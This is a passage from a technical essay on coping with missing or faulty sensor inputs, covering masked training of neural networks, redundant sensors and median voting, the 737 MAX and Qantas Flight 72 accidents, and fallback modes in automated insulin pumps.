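*Knockout* (Nguyen, Karaman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical justification for this method. The earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.8 illustrates it. Suppose the outcome is the square of X₂. During training, the model receives many cases in which X₁ is close to 1 and the same placeholder replaces X₂. The true values of X₂ vary around 0.8, and the outcomes average 1.00. The model can't distinguish these cases, so it has to give them all the same forecast. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome, 1.00, whereas inserting the best single estimate of X₂, 0.8, gave 0.64.

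In general, with o for the visible inputs and m for the hidden ones, the model learns

P(Y | xₒ) = ∫ P(Y | xₒ, xₘ) P(xₘ | xₒ) dxₘ

A model trained with masked inputs learns to output the average forecast over all the values the hidden inputs might have, weighted by how likely each is given the visible inputs. Multiple imputation approximates the same average by drawing values for the hidden inputs each time the model runs. Masked training does the averaging during training, and nobody has to model the distribution of the hidden inputs.

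The result depends on drawing the masks independently of the data. If the software hid X₂ mainly when it was large, the model would learn to predict the average outcome for large values when X₂ is missing. Because the masks are random, the model also learns that a missing value carries no information. Among the trauma patients in Bordeaux, however, a missing oxygen entry was associated with severe injury.

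Nguyen and colleagues use two placeholders when the training records already have gaps. In a model that forecasts Alzheimer's disease, they used 10 for inputs that the training procedure hid and −10 for those missing from the original records. The model can then learn to treat the two kinds of gap differently.

The developer must also decide how often to draw each mask. The total loss is

Σ P(mask) × (average loss with that mask)

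so a pattern that training seldom includes has little influence on the weights. If the software hides each of ten inputs independently with probability 0.2, about 11% of the training cases keep all ten. One particular pattern with five gaps occurs in only about one case in 9,500. Nguyen and colleagues leave about half of their training batches complete to protect accuracy when nothing is missing.

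### Why the placeholder must not look like a reading

Developers often standardize inputs so that each has an average of 0, and then use 0 as the placeholder for missing values. In the example above, a patient whose X₁ is 1 and whose X₂ is measured at 0 has an outcome of 0. If X₂ is hidden, the proper forecast is 1.00, but the placeholder gives the model the same inputs in both cases.

A continuous quantity is rarely measured at exactly 0, which is why the 2021 imputation theorem allows almost any filling rule. But a neural network computes a continuous function, so it has difficulty predicting nearly 0 when X₂ is measured at 0.01 and 1.00 when X₂ is exactly 0. A placeholder of 10 is ten standard deviations from the average, far from almost all real readings, so the network can change gradually from one rule to the other across the gap between those readings and the placeholder.

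To mark a missing value, Nguyen and colleagues recommend an extra category for categorical inputs, such as blood type, and −1 for inputs scaled between 0 and 1. Out-of-range values can make training unstable for images, so they instead use an image of zeros or the average image, either of which is very unlike any individual picture. In their simulations with nine inputs, up to three of which were missing, placeholders outside the normal range generally led to better forecasts than average values did. Both versions of masked training outperformed mean imputation and missForest.

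Their results on medical images are more mixed. One test involved detecting prostate cancer from three kinds of MRI image: T2-weighted, diffusion-weighted (DWI) and apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) maps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the proportion of cancers found with the proportion of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The comparison model was trained only on complete sets of images. When an image was missing, the model received zeros in place of that image's features.

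| Images available | Trained on complete sets | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | 0.432 | 0.639 |
| DWI | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| ADC | 0.687 | 0.601 |
| T2 and DWI | 0.510 | 0.667 |
| T2 and ADC | 0.652 | 0.649 |
| ADC and DWI | 0.706 | 0.677 |
| All three | 0.673 | 0.688 |

The model trained with masking did better than the ordinary model whenever the ADC map was missing, by a wide margin in two of the three cases. When the ADC map was present but another image was missing, the ordinary model did as well or better. A hospital that never loses the ADC map would therefore gain almost nothing from masking. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a strong model trained for each pattern of missing images. That comparison would matter to a developer who expects only a few patterns and could practically train a separate model for each.

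### Robots that lose a sensor while moving

*Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) describes a failure on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars. Extreme temperature changes disabled its inclinometer, which measures tilt, and engineers sent a software patch that changed how the navigation program started up. A walking robot that loses a sensor in mid-step can't wait for a patch, so it needs a controller that can already work without that sensor.

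In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) trained such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, while hiding a random subset of the sensors. According to their project page, the controller receives readings from joint sensors and other small inputs along with a mask that marks which are missing, so it needs no special placeholder to recognize a gap. For cameras, training leaves out the image, which is possible because the network is a transformer and can accept a varying number of inputs.

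In tests on two-legged walking and object handling, in simulation and on real robots, controllers trained with this method coped with failures of cameras and of the sensors that measure the robot's own body. Masking did not significantly lengthen training.

*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) tested masking on simulated four-legged robots. It hid 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the sensor data in each of two training stages, and averaged the results over 5,000 trials on five types of terrain. The controller trained without masking performed very well with complete data but poorly when data were missing. Masking mattered more in the second stage, when the robot acted on its own decisions. This is plausible because a bad step changes what the sensors measure next, so one error can lead to situations that never arose with complete data.

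### Wearable and hospital recordings

People take watches off to charge them, and sensors lose contact with the skin, so large collections of wearable data are full of gaps. Google's *LSM-2* (2025) trains directly on 40 million hours of such data. It hides additional readings and combines these artificial gaps with the "inherited" ones already in the data. Reconstructions can be checked only in the artificial gaps, because the true readings for the inherited ones are unknown.

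After this general training, developers can adapt the model to particular tasks, such as classification. *LSM-2* reports that removing whole sensors or periods of time reduced its model's performance much less than that of a comparison model trained on imputed data. This is direct evidence against filling the gaps before training, although it comes from the developers of the model that did better. That model was still sensitive to some losses, consistent with what physiologists know about which signals matter for each task.

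*MuteBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on nine clinical and wearable datasets and distinguished two kinds of loss. A whole channel can disappear, such as when an electrode falls off, or a channel can continue but lose a stretch of time, such as when movement disturbs the contact. The study removed each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%, or removed 20% or 50% of each channel's duration in blocks.

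A model could handle one kind of loss well and the other badly. CLIMB, which processes each channel independently, had its AUC fall by only 0.014 on one set of heart recordings at the 50% rate of channel loss. FuseMoE, which relies more on shared components to combine the channels, had its AUC fall by 0.075 on a different set of heart recordings, from a starting point of only 0.677. On that second set, ShaSpec's AUC fell by just 0.007 when half of each channel's duration was missing. But on a set of intensive-care records, where ShaSpec already performed badly with complete data, its F1 score fell from 0.122 to zero when 20% of the channels were missing.

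The sixth model, Maestro, is the clearest test of masked training. Its training hides more channels over time, and Zheng and colleagues found that this protected the model reliably only up to the highest rate of missing channels used in training. It also did not fully protect the model against gaps in time. On sleep recordings, Maestro's F1 score fell from 0.698 to 0.443 when half of each channel's duration was missing. The other five models trained on data with the same kinds and rates of gaps as the tests, so their results apply only to losses that a developer has foreseen.

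Zheng and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a diffusion model, using three of the six models and one set of heart recordings. This improved classification when stretches of time were missing, but made almost no difference when whole channels were missing, because too little data remained to guide the reconstruction. One data set is not conclusive, but the results suggest using imputation when a channel is interrupted and masked training when a whole channel is lost.

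### Cars that lose cameras or lidar

Many automated-driving systems combine camera images and lidar measurements into one overhead map of the car's surroundings. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested how three detectors of this type respond to lost sensors, using variants of nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises, averaged over categories such as cars and pedestrians. A perfect score is 100.

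Without lidar, the original detectors scored 0.0, although their cameras still worked. Their scores fell less when they lost cameras and kept lidar. Zhang and colleagues attribute the zero score partly to training with both sensors, which had made the detectors rely too heavily on lidar. The missing lidar data also disrupted the combined map, so the detectors could not use the camera data.

The alternative, Grace-BEV, adds a path that builds the map from camera images alone, and this path is trained first. A second stage trains the parts that combine the sensors, with both sensors present in 50% of cases, only cameras in 25% and only lidar in 25%. The final stage adjusts the whole network using the same proportions. Without lidar, the best of the resulting detectors scored 34.7. This is a large improvement on zero, but the detector still missed or misplaced many objects. Grace-BEV also changes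 the structure of the detector, so the gain does not measure the effect of masking alone.

*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that weights cameras and lidar separately at each point on the map, according to signs of reliability such as the density of lidar points. The detector is also trained with sensors hidden at random to make it more robust to partial sensor loss.

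An overall detection score does not show which objects a detector has stopped finding. Suppose a detector scores 70 in each of ten categories, and its overall score is the average. If it loses a sensor and can no longer detect pedestrians, the average falls to 63, so it keeps 90% of its score. It would also keep 90% if every category fell to 63, but a detector that misses every pedestrian is far more dangerous in a city.

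Rare situations within a category affect the score even less. A child running out from behind a parked van counts as one pedestrian, the same as an adult standing safely on the pavement. If one pedestrian in a thousand is in the car's path, a detector could miss all of those and its score would barely drop. An object outside the ten nuScenes categories, such as a fallen tree, does not count at all. To judge whether a car can safely continue without lidar, a developer would need the detection rate for objects in the car's path, broken down by type and distance, and enough dangerous cases to measure it.

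### The cost when every input is present

Critics of masked training object that it may reduce accuracy in normal operation to prepare for rare failures. This loss is easy to calculate for a simple model. Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₂, again with a correlation of 0.8 and a variance of 1 for each input. With both inputs present, the best weight on X₁ is 1, and the forecast is perfect. With X₂ missing, the best weight is 1.8, because X₁ is also used to estimate X₂.

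A linear model with a single weight for X₁ has to use the same weight whether or not X₂ is present, so it has to compromise. If training hides X₂ half the time and uses 0 as the placeholder, the best weights are about 1.59 for X₁ and 0.53 for X₂. With both inputs present, the average squared error rises from 0 to about 0.12, or 3.5% of the outcome's variance. With X₂ missing, it is 0.40, compared with 0.36 for a model fitted to that case. Two submodels, one for each case, would avoid the compromise. A large neural network can also avoid it by applying different rules depending on which inputs are present. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn that their method may work less well with simple models or limited training data.

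*Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), an early study using simulated driving, found that controllers trained with random sensor loss learned much faster than those trained without it but ended up performing slightly worse. Later experiments with larger networks mostly found no such drop in performance. With all sensors working, Grace-BEV improved detection by up to 1.4 points, and in the prostate test masked training scored slightly higher with all three images. In a separate test by Nguyen and colleagues on outlining brain tumours, the masked and ordinary models performed equally well with complete data. The objection is therefore strongest for small clinical formulas, where submodels are a practical alternative.

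### Masks that do not resemble real faults

Masked training works best when the data hidden during training resembles the data that later goes missing. In a test on identifying trees from street and aerial photographs, Nguyen and colleagues compared hiding individual image features during training with hiding all the features of one photograph. When only the street photograph was available, the model trained with all of a photograph's features hidden had an F1 score of 0.417, compared with 0.381 for the model trained with individual features hidden. Developers who know that a camera will fail as a unit can likewise hide all of its features together during training.

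Faulty inputs are harder to handle than missing ones. If a sensor's readings are all too high by the same amount, nothing marks them as missing, so the software does not insert the placeholder and the model uses the wrong readings. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, therefore trained a network on simulated faults. They took one-second recordings of eleven signals from a racing car, including steering angle and acceleration, and corrupted parts of them by replacing readings with the sensor's average, shifting them by a constant of up to three standard deviations, or adding random noise. The network learned to reconstruct the original readings. They then kept its weights fixed and trained a smaller network on its output to estimate the car's sideways speed.

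They compared this with a network that skipped the reconstruction, and with one trained only with readings replaced by their average, as in ordinary masking. With working sensors, the new method was more accurate than the network without reconstruction on the track used for training, and equally accurate on a new one. It was the most accurate of the three when readings had a constant shift, and it also performed well when a sensor's readings doubled, a fault absent from its training. Ordinary masking worked best when the test replaced readings with their average, the fault used in its training. But with shifted readings on the new track, it did worse than the network without reconstruction, so training on the wrong kind of failure can leave a model less robust than not training on failures at all.

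Brandt and colleagues then tested the method on a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a skidpad. The network estimated the sideslip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, and the controller used the estimate to steer. The researchers corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With a network that had not been trained on faults, the safety driver had to intervene after a few seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual edge of the track on the second. With the new method, the car followed a stable path. The test shows that the benefit carries over to a real car, but a handful of runs is too few to establish a failure rate. The method also compensates for a fault without reporting it, so nobody knows to repair the sensor.

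The new method failed when the researchers corrupted the measurement of the car's forward speed, and the car's path became unstable. The comparison network, running in parallel, produced even worse estimates. The sideslip angle depends directly on forward speed, and the other sensors may not have provided enough information to replace that measurement. A second, independent speed sensor could supply the missing information, which more training cannot do.

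## The case for spare sensors and cross-checks

Advocates of redundancy base their argument on the limit that Brandt and colleagues' network reached on the skidpad. No algorithm can recover information that nobody measured, so if a system depends on a quantity, its designers should measure it more than once.

In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, the best possible estimate of a missing X₂ from X₁ has an error variance of 0.36. Now suppose that a spare sensor also measures X₂, with an error variance of 0.04. Combining its reading with the estimate from X₁ gives a variance of

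1 / (1/0.36 + 1/0.04) = 0.036

which is a tenth as large. A spare also helps against silent faults, because two sensors that measure the same quantity can reveal a fault by disagreeing.

### Comparing two sensors and voting among three

With two sensors, the software subtracts one reading from the other and reports a fault if the difference stays above a threshold for a set time. The threshold has to allow for ordinary differences between healthy sensors and still catch a dangerous error. The comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, so if one airspeed reading is 250 knots and the other is 180, the software has to switch off whatever depends on airspeed, find other evidence or leave the decision to a pilot.

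When two sensors disagree, a third can resolve the disagreement. The usual method is to take the median, the middle of the three readings. If the readings are 250, 252 and 180 knots, the median is 250, while the average is 227. The median stays at 250 however far the faulty sensor's reading drops. The software can get a good value without identifying the faulty sensor, although it can also stop using a sensor whose readings stay too far from the median.

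Suppose that each sensor has a probability of 0.01 of failing during some period, that the failures are independent, and that failed sensors all give similar wrong readings. Voting among three then fails if at least two sensors fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is more than 30 times better than a single sensor. The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because if one sensor fails high and another fails low, the median is still the working sensor's reading.

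A system that compares two sensors acts on a wrong value only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.0001, so it lets through fewer wrong values than a three-sensor vote. However, when exactly one of the two sensors fails, which has a probability of about 0.02, the system loses the function that depended on them. Adding one spare therefore makes the system much less likely to act on a wrong value, but it shuts down about twice as often as a single sensor would have failed.

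### When one event disables several sensors

These figures depend heavily on independence. A simple reliability model divides each sensor's failures into those that affect it alone and those that come from a shared cause and affect every sensor. If 10% of failures are common-cause, the shared event has a probability of 0.001 and each sensor's own failures have a probability of 0.009. Voting among three now fails with a probability of about

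0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

The total is four times what it was, and the shared cause accounts for about four-fifths of it.

| Arrangement | Wrong value used, all failures independent | Wrong value used, 10% common-cause | Function lost through disagreement, 10% common-cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Two sensors compared | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.018 |
| Median of three sensors | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0 |

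Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. With five sensors and a majority vote, the total is still about 0.0010, because the shared event alone contributes 0.001. Designers gain more by keeping three sensors and reducing the shared causes. Cutting the common-cause share from 10% to 1% lowers the total to about 0.0004.

One way to do this is to use dissimilar sensors, which measure the same quantity by different physical means. For example, ice crystals blocked all the pitot tubes on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, but the virtual airspeed sensor described earlier does not depend on those tubes. A finger-prick test gives an independent check on a glucose sensor because lying on the sensor does not change the blood in a fingertip. Dissimilar sensors are harder to compare, however, because they respond to changes at different speeds and have different normal errors. The threshold for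 disagreement therefore usually has to be wider.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed the design before letting the aircraft fly again. Its report, FAA (2020), attributes the nose-down movements on both flights to an automatic function that acted on wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor. House Transportation Committee (2020), a set of preliminary findings from the US Congress, also names this function as one of several key factors in both crashes.

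The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, such as near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

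Every 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the cockpit. Seattle Times reporter Gates explains in *FAA cautions airlines on maintenance of sensors* that MCAS used only one sensor per flight, alternating between the two. On each flight, the aircraft therefore carried a spare sensor that MCAS did not use.

On the Lion Air aircraft, Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left a replacement sensor miscalibrated. The aircraft's electronics could detect a broken circuit, but this sensor's circuit was intact, so they passed on its false angles as valid. MCAS then moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees per command, which takes about nine seconds. The pilots could override it with the trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing a switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a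 high angle. Each command started from the stabilizer's current position, so several commands together could move it too far for the pilots to counter by pulling on the column.

Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an alert when the sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

In the redesigned software, MCAS uses both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time with the flaps up, the software switches off MCAS and a related speed-trim function for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. Boeing describes the comparison as one of several added layers of protection.

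Below that threshold, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output. Suppose the previous output was 3 degrees, the left sensor still reads 3 and the right one jumps to 8. The middle value is 3, so the jump has no effect. This method is meant for small, rapid errors and works well against them, but it works less well against a steady error. If the right sensor always reads 5 degrees too high and the true angle falls from 10 degrees to 2, the readings fall to 2 and 7, and the output stops at 7.

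Boeing also limited the harm that a wrong reading can do. MCAS can now give only one nose-down command for each episode of high angle of attack, and the software stops MCAS before it moves the stabilizer too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. These limits still work if both sensors are wrong at the same time.

Switching off MCAS when its two sensors disagree is reasonable because the aircraft can fly without it. MCAS acts in conditions that airliners seldom enter, and tests by Boeing and the FAA found that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without it. Two sensors and an off switch would not be enough for a function that the aircraft needed continuously.

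The new software is more lenient when a sensor is known to have failed. If the electronics detect a broken circuit, MCAS keeps running on the remaining sensor, with nothing to compare it against. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable and because any false activation would be limited to a single command. The first reason depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, as the arithmetic above suggests.

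The two flight control computers now also check each other's stabilizer commands. The standby computer does this check with the same data as the active one, so the check can detect a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor.

The FAA had certified the original design, so it was partly reviewing its own work. It also finished the review before the Ethiopian investigators published their final report on the second crash, and relied on their preliminary and interim findings.

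### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the dive to wrong angle-of-attack data from one unit, although the aircraft had three. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the data got past the checks.

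Each of the three units supplied the flight control computers with angle of attack, airspeed and other quantities. Two minutes before the dive, one of them began sending brief wrong values, or spikes, probably because it was putting one quantity's label on another's value. It marked the spikes in angle of attack as valid data. The other two units worked normally.

For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, but Airbus had a good reason not to do this for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right, so when the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way (a common-cause failure) and outvote the correct one. During a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the software rejected the correct data from sensor 1.

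Airbus therefore changed the algorithm. In normal operation, the computers averaged sensors 1 and 2 and limited how quickly the result could change. If either sensor differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last valid value. If a sensor stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected the unit that supplied its data and used sensor 3 instead for the rest of the flight.

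The stored value could not last longer because the true angle can change quickly in a manoeuvre, and Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the maximum. The computers therefore had to take a fresh reading at the end. They accepted this one reading without comparing the sensors and without limiting its rate of change. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with the following steps:

1. Sensor 1's value spikes while the true angle is about 2.3 degrees. The computer starts using its stored value of 2.3 degrees.
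2. The spike ends in less than a second, so the computer does not reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, another spike is present, at 50.6 degrees. The computer averages it with sensor 2's reading of 2.3 degrees and gets about 26 degrees.
4. Two functions that guard against high angles of attack respond to the false value. Together they move the elevators by 10 degrees to push the nose down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls have no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

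The aircraft descended 690 feet. A plain median would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees throughout, because two of the three sensors were right. The ATSB says the same fault would not have significantly affected the Airbus A320 or A380, whose algorithms do not store a value. Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing a weakness of voting.

The A330 also had three primary flight control computers for redundancy, each with two channels that checked each other and ran software written by different teams. During the dive, the channels disagreed because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different moments, and control passed to another computer. But that computer used the same algorithm, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, though less severely. The mistake was in the specification that the teams had all worked from, so extra computers could not correct it.

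Before the A330 entered service, Airbus assessed the risk that a false angle of attack would force the nose down. It identified only one way this could happen, which was two units giving wrong values at the same time, and calculated the probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. In the accident, only one unit was faulty, but an algorithm mishandled the spikes in its data. The voting arithmetic also assumes that the voting software works correctly.

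Even so, the algorithm was usually effective. In 2006 the same unit on the same aircraft had the same kind of fault, with false stall warnings over 30 minutes, and the crew reported no effect on the flight path. The ATSB knew of no other dive of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million hours, within the limit of one per 10 million for a failure of this severity. But a single event is weak evidence about a rate, and the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about two per 10 million, which is over the limit.

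Airbus later redesigned the algorithm. According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any one of the three units no longer affects it.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Companies disagree about whether an automated car needs more than one kind of sensor. Tesla relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that adding lidar or radar makes a car less safe, because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict with the cameras'. He has also dismissed lidar as an unnecessary expense. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses cameras, lidar and radar, and argues that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Zoox, another robotaxi company, also combines several kinds of sensor. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a paper by two Zoox employees, describes robustness to partial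 sensor failures as "critical for ensuring safety".

Musk's objection is correct for software that combines its sensors badly. Suppose a camera system estimates the distance to an obstacle with a typical error of 6 metres, and lidar measures it with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, a plain average of the two has a typical error of about 3 metres, three times that of lidar alone. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its error variance brings the error just below 1 metre. An extra sensor helps if the software has an accurate estimate of each sensor's reliability at that moment. A silent fault in the lidar would make the weights wrong and could make the combined estimate worse than one from cameras alone.

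Removing the lidar ends the conflict, but the camera's 6-metre error remains, and the car loses a measurement that could have revealed it. Extra cameras reduce what the voting example called independent failures, because the others can provide a check if one is dirty or broken. They help much less with common-cause failures, such as darkness, fog or low sun affecting many cameras at once. These conditions feature in a US investigation of Tesla's driving software.

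*OctoSense* (Bisulco, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison. The team recorded 59 hours of driving on Long Island and in Philadelphia. They trained a network on data from a colour camera, an event camera (which records changes in brightness at each pixel), lidar and a motion sensor, while hiding random parts of the input. They compared it with networks that used only colour images. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in estimating distances between 3 and 200 metres.

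| Network and the sensors available in the test | Error by day (m) | Error at night (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing camera-only network | 6.38 | 9.51 |
| Camera-only video network trained on the same recordings | 7.41 | 10.20 |
| Mixed-sensor network, all sensors | 4.73 | 6.08 |
| Mixed-sensor network without lidar | 6.74 | 9.55 |
| Mixed-sensor network without the colour camera | 4.70 | 5.99 |
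| Mixed-sensor network with only the colour camera | 7.20 | 10.09 |

The mixed-sensor network's error was lower by 1.65 metres during the day and by 3.43 metres at night, when cameras receive less light. Nearly all of the advantage came from lidar. On recordings with degraded sensors, the mixed-sensor network's error was 4.77 metres, compared with 7.40 metres for the best camera-only network.

The last row is the most relevant to Musk's argument. With the camera alone, the network trained on several sensors did slightly better than the video network trained only on camera images from the same recordings. This suggests that training with several sensors did not confuse the network or make it rely too little on its camera. Without lidar, but with its other sensors, it roughly matched the best existing camera-only network. But the ordinary detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested scored zero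 without lidar, so a mixed-sensor car gets this benefit only if its developers train it to work when a sensor is missing.

Bisulco and colleagues also ran the best existing camera-only network on images from a second colour camera. Its distance error hardly changed, at 6.40 metres by day and 9.51 metres at night. This fits the argument for dissimilar sensors. However, the team did not retrain the network to use both cameras, so a car maker that designs its software around many cameras could gain more from the extra ones.

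These distance tests favour lidar because the researchers calculated the "true" distances from lidar scans. Their test of labelling roads, cars and other parts of the scene favours cameras, since the correct answers came from another network's analysis of camera images. In that test, the mixed-sensor network and the best camera-only network were practically equal, scoring 0.411 and 0.410 out of 1.

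The advantage also shrank when the researchers tested their network on recordings made with different cameras in different positions. The network's distance error was 9.05 metres, against 9.29 for the best camera-only network, and one camera-only network was better at estimating the vehicle's own movement. A network that combines several sensors may depend on how they are arranged, so a manufacturer that changes the arrangement may have to collect new data and retrain the network.

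The recordings support Tesla's point about complexity, too. Bisulco and colleagues had to fit a filter to the event cameras because infrared light from the lidar interfered with them. They discarded 16 of the 75 hours of driving they recorded because lidar data were missing for more than five seconds, other sensors' data were corrupt, or packets had been lost. A commercial car should have more dependable hardware than a research prototype, but each added sensor still needs calibration, wiring, computing power and maintenance.

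A smaller distance error does not necessarily mean fewer crashes because, like the detection scores discussed earlier, it is an average that mixes distant buildings with nearby pedestrians. Crash statistics for Tesla and Waymo would not isolate the effect of the sensors either, because the companies' cars also differ in their software, where they drive and whether a person supervises them. A fair test would run the same driving software with and without lidar on the same roads and count how often each version missed something in the car's path.

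## The case for falling back to a reduced mode or stopping

Even a car with cameras, lidar and radar can lose so much of its view that it should not keep driving normally. Supporters of degraded modes argue that a system with doubtful inputs should do less, following a plan its designers set and tested in advance.

A system that fills in a lost input keeps making the same decisions with the same authority. Its safety depends on how accurate the estimate is, often in conditions that the developers never saw. A reduced mode can run on fewer inputs and have less power to do harm. Boeing limited the redesigned MCAS for the same reason. A simple mode is also easier to test thoroughly. Its designers have months to compare the options, while a pilot or driver may have seconds.

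The price is lost capability, which users pay for every false alarm as well as every real fault.

### The parts of a degraded mode

Designers first need to decide what triggers the reduced mode. A short delay before switching keeps a single missing reading from interrupting operation, but the system runs on old data during the delay.

They also have to decide what the system may still do. A car, for instance, should be able to stop within the distance it can reliably see. If the brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow the car at a rate a, a car travelling at speed v needs

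vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car that can see 60 metres ahead may drive at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). If it loses a sensor and can see only 40 metres, it has to slow to 16 metres a second (58 km/h). It doesn't have to stop, unless 58 km/h is dangerously slow for the road.

Some reduced modes are safe only for a while, so they need a time limit and a next step for when that limit runs out. The system also needs to alert the user to the lost functions while there is still time to act.

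Finally, the system needs a condition for returning to normal operation. If one good reading is enough, a loose connection can make it switch back and forth between modes. The A330 algorithm in the Qantas accident failed during this return, when it accepted a new reading without checking it.

### An insulin pump without glucose readings

When an insulin pump stops receiving glucose readings, it usually falls back to a *basal rate*, a steady background flow of insulin, because stopping delivery could endanger the wearer. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* warns that these pumps use only rapid-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting insulin in the body if delivery fails. Glucose can then rise very high, and the wearer may develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

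The Omnipod 5 pump normally adjusts its insulin every five minutes, using current and predicted glucose. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), the pump enters a state called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without a glucose reading. Every five minutes in this state, it compares the basal rate that the user has programmed for that time of day with an "adaptive rate" and delivers the lower one. The software derives the adaptive rate from the user's total daily insulin over recent weeks.

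Suppose the last reading arrives at 2:00 a.m., when the programmed rate is 0.8 units an hour and the adaptive rate is 1.0. At 2:20 the pump enters the limited state and delivers 0.8 units an hour. An alarm sounds at 3:00 and repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it. A new alarm follows every hour while readings are still missing. The pump stays in the limited state until readings return, with no time limit.

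If the pump had already paused insulin at 2 a.m. because it predicted low glucose, it extends the pause to a total of no more than one hour, then resumes at the lower rate. The pause is based on an old reading, so it needs an expiry time for the same reason a held glucose value does.

The MiniMed 780G has a stricter time limit. According to Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide*, the pump delivers a fixed basal rate for up to four hours when the user must act before normal automation can continue. Medtronic bases this rate on past insulin delivery and intends it to minimize the risk of low glucose while readings are unavailable. The screen shows a countdown. If the last reading arrived at 2 a.m., the pump leaves automation at 6 a.m. and enters Manual mode, where it follows the user's programmed basal pattern.

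| | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 20 minutes without readings | More than 5 minutes without readings |
| Insulin | Lower of the programmed and adaptive rates | Fixed rate based on past delivery |
| Time limit | None | 4 hours, then Manual mode |
| Alert | "Limited" on the screen after 20 minutes, alarm after 1 hour | Dashes in place of the reading, a countdown, and an alert if the user has to act |
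| Return to automation | When readings return | No action after brief interruptions; after Manual mode, a new blood test and other conditions |

Leaving Manual mode requires a blood test, and the other conditions include a working sensor and no large dose or temporary rate in progress. The blood test gives the pump an independent check on the sensor when the sensor's recent record is poor. It also means a user who sleeps through the alert stays in Manual mode after the sensor recovers, whereas the Omnipod would have resumed by itself.

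The Omnipod's rule of taking the lower of two rates guards against low glucose, which can become dangerous quickly, but lets glucose rise. If automation would have averaged 1.2 units an hour overnight, eight hours at 0.8 leaves the user 3.2 units short. For someone whose glucose falls by about 50 milligrams per decilitre per unit, that shortfall would leave glucose roughly 160 milligrams per decilitre higher. Both pumps also depend to some extent on programmed rates that the user may not have checked for months, because automation normally overrides them.

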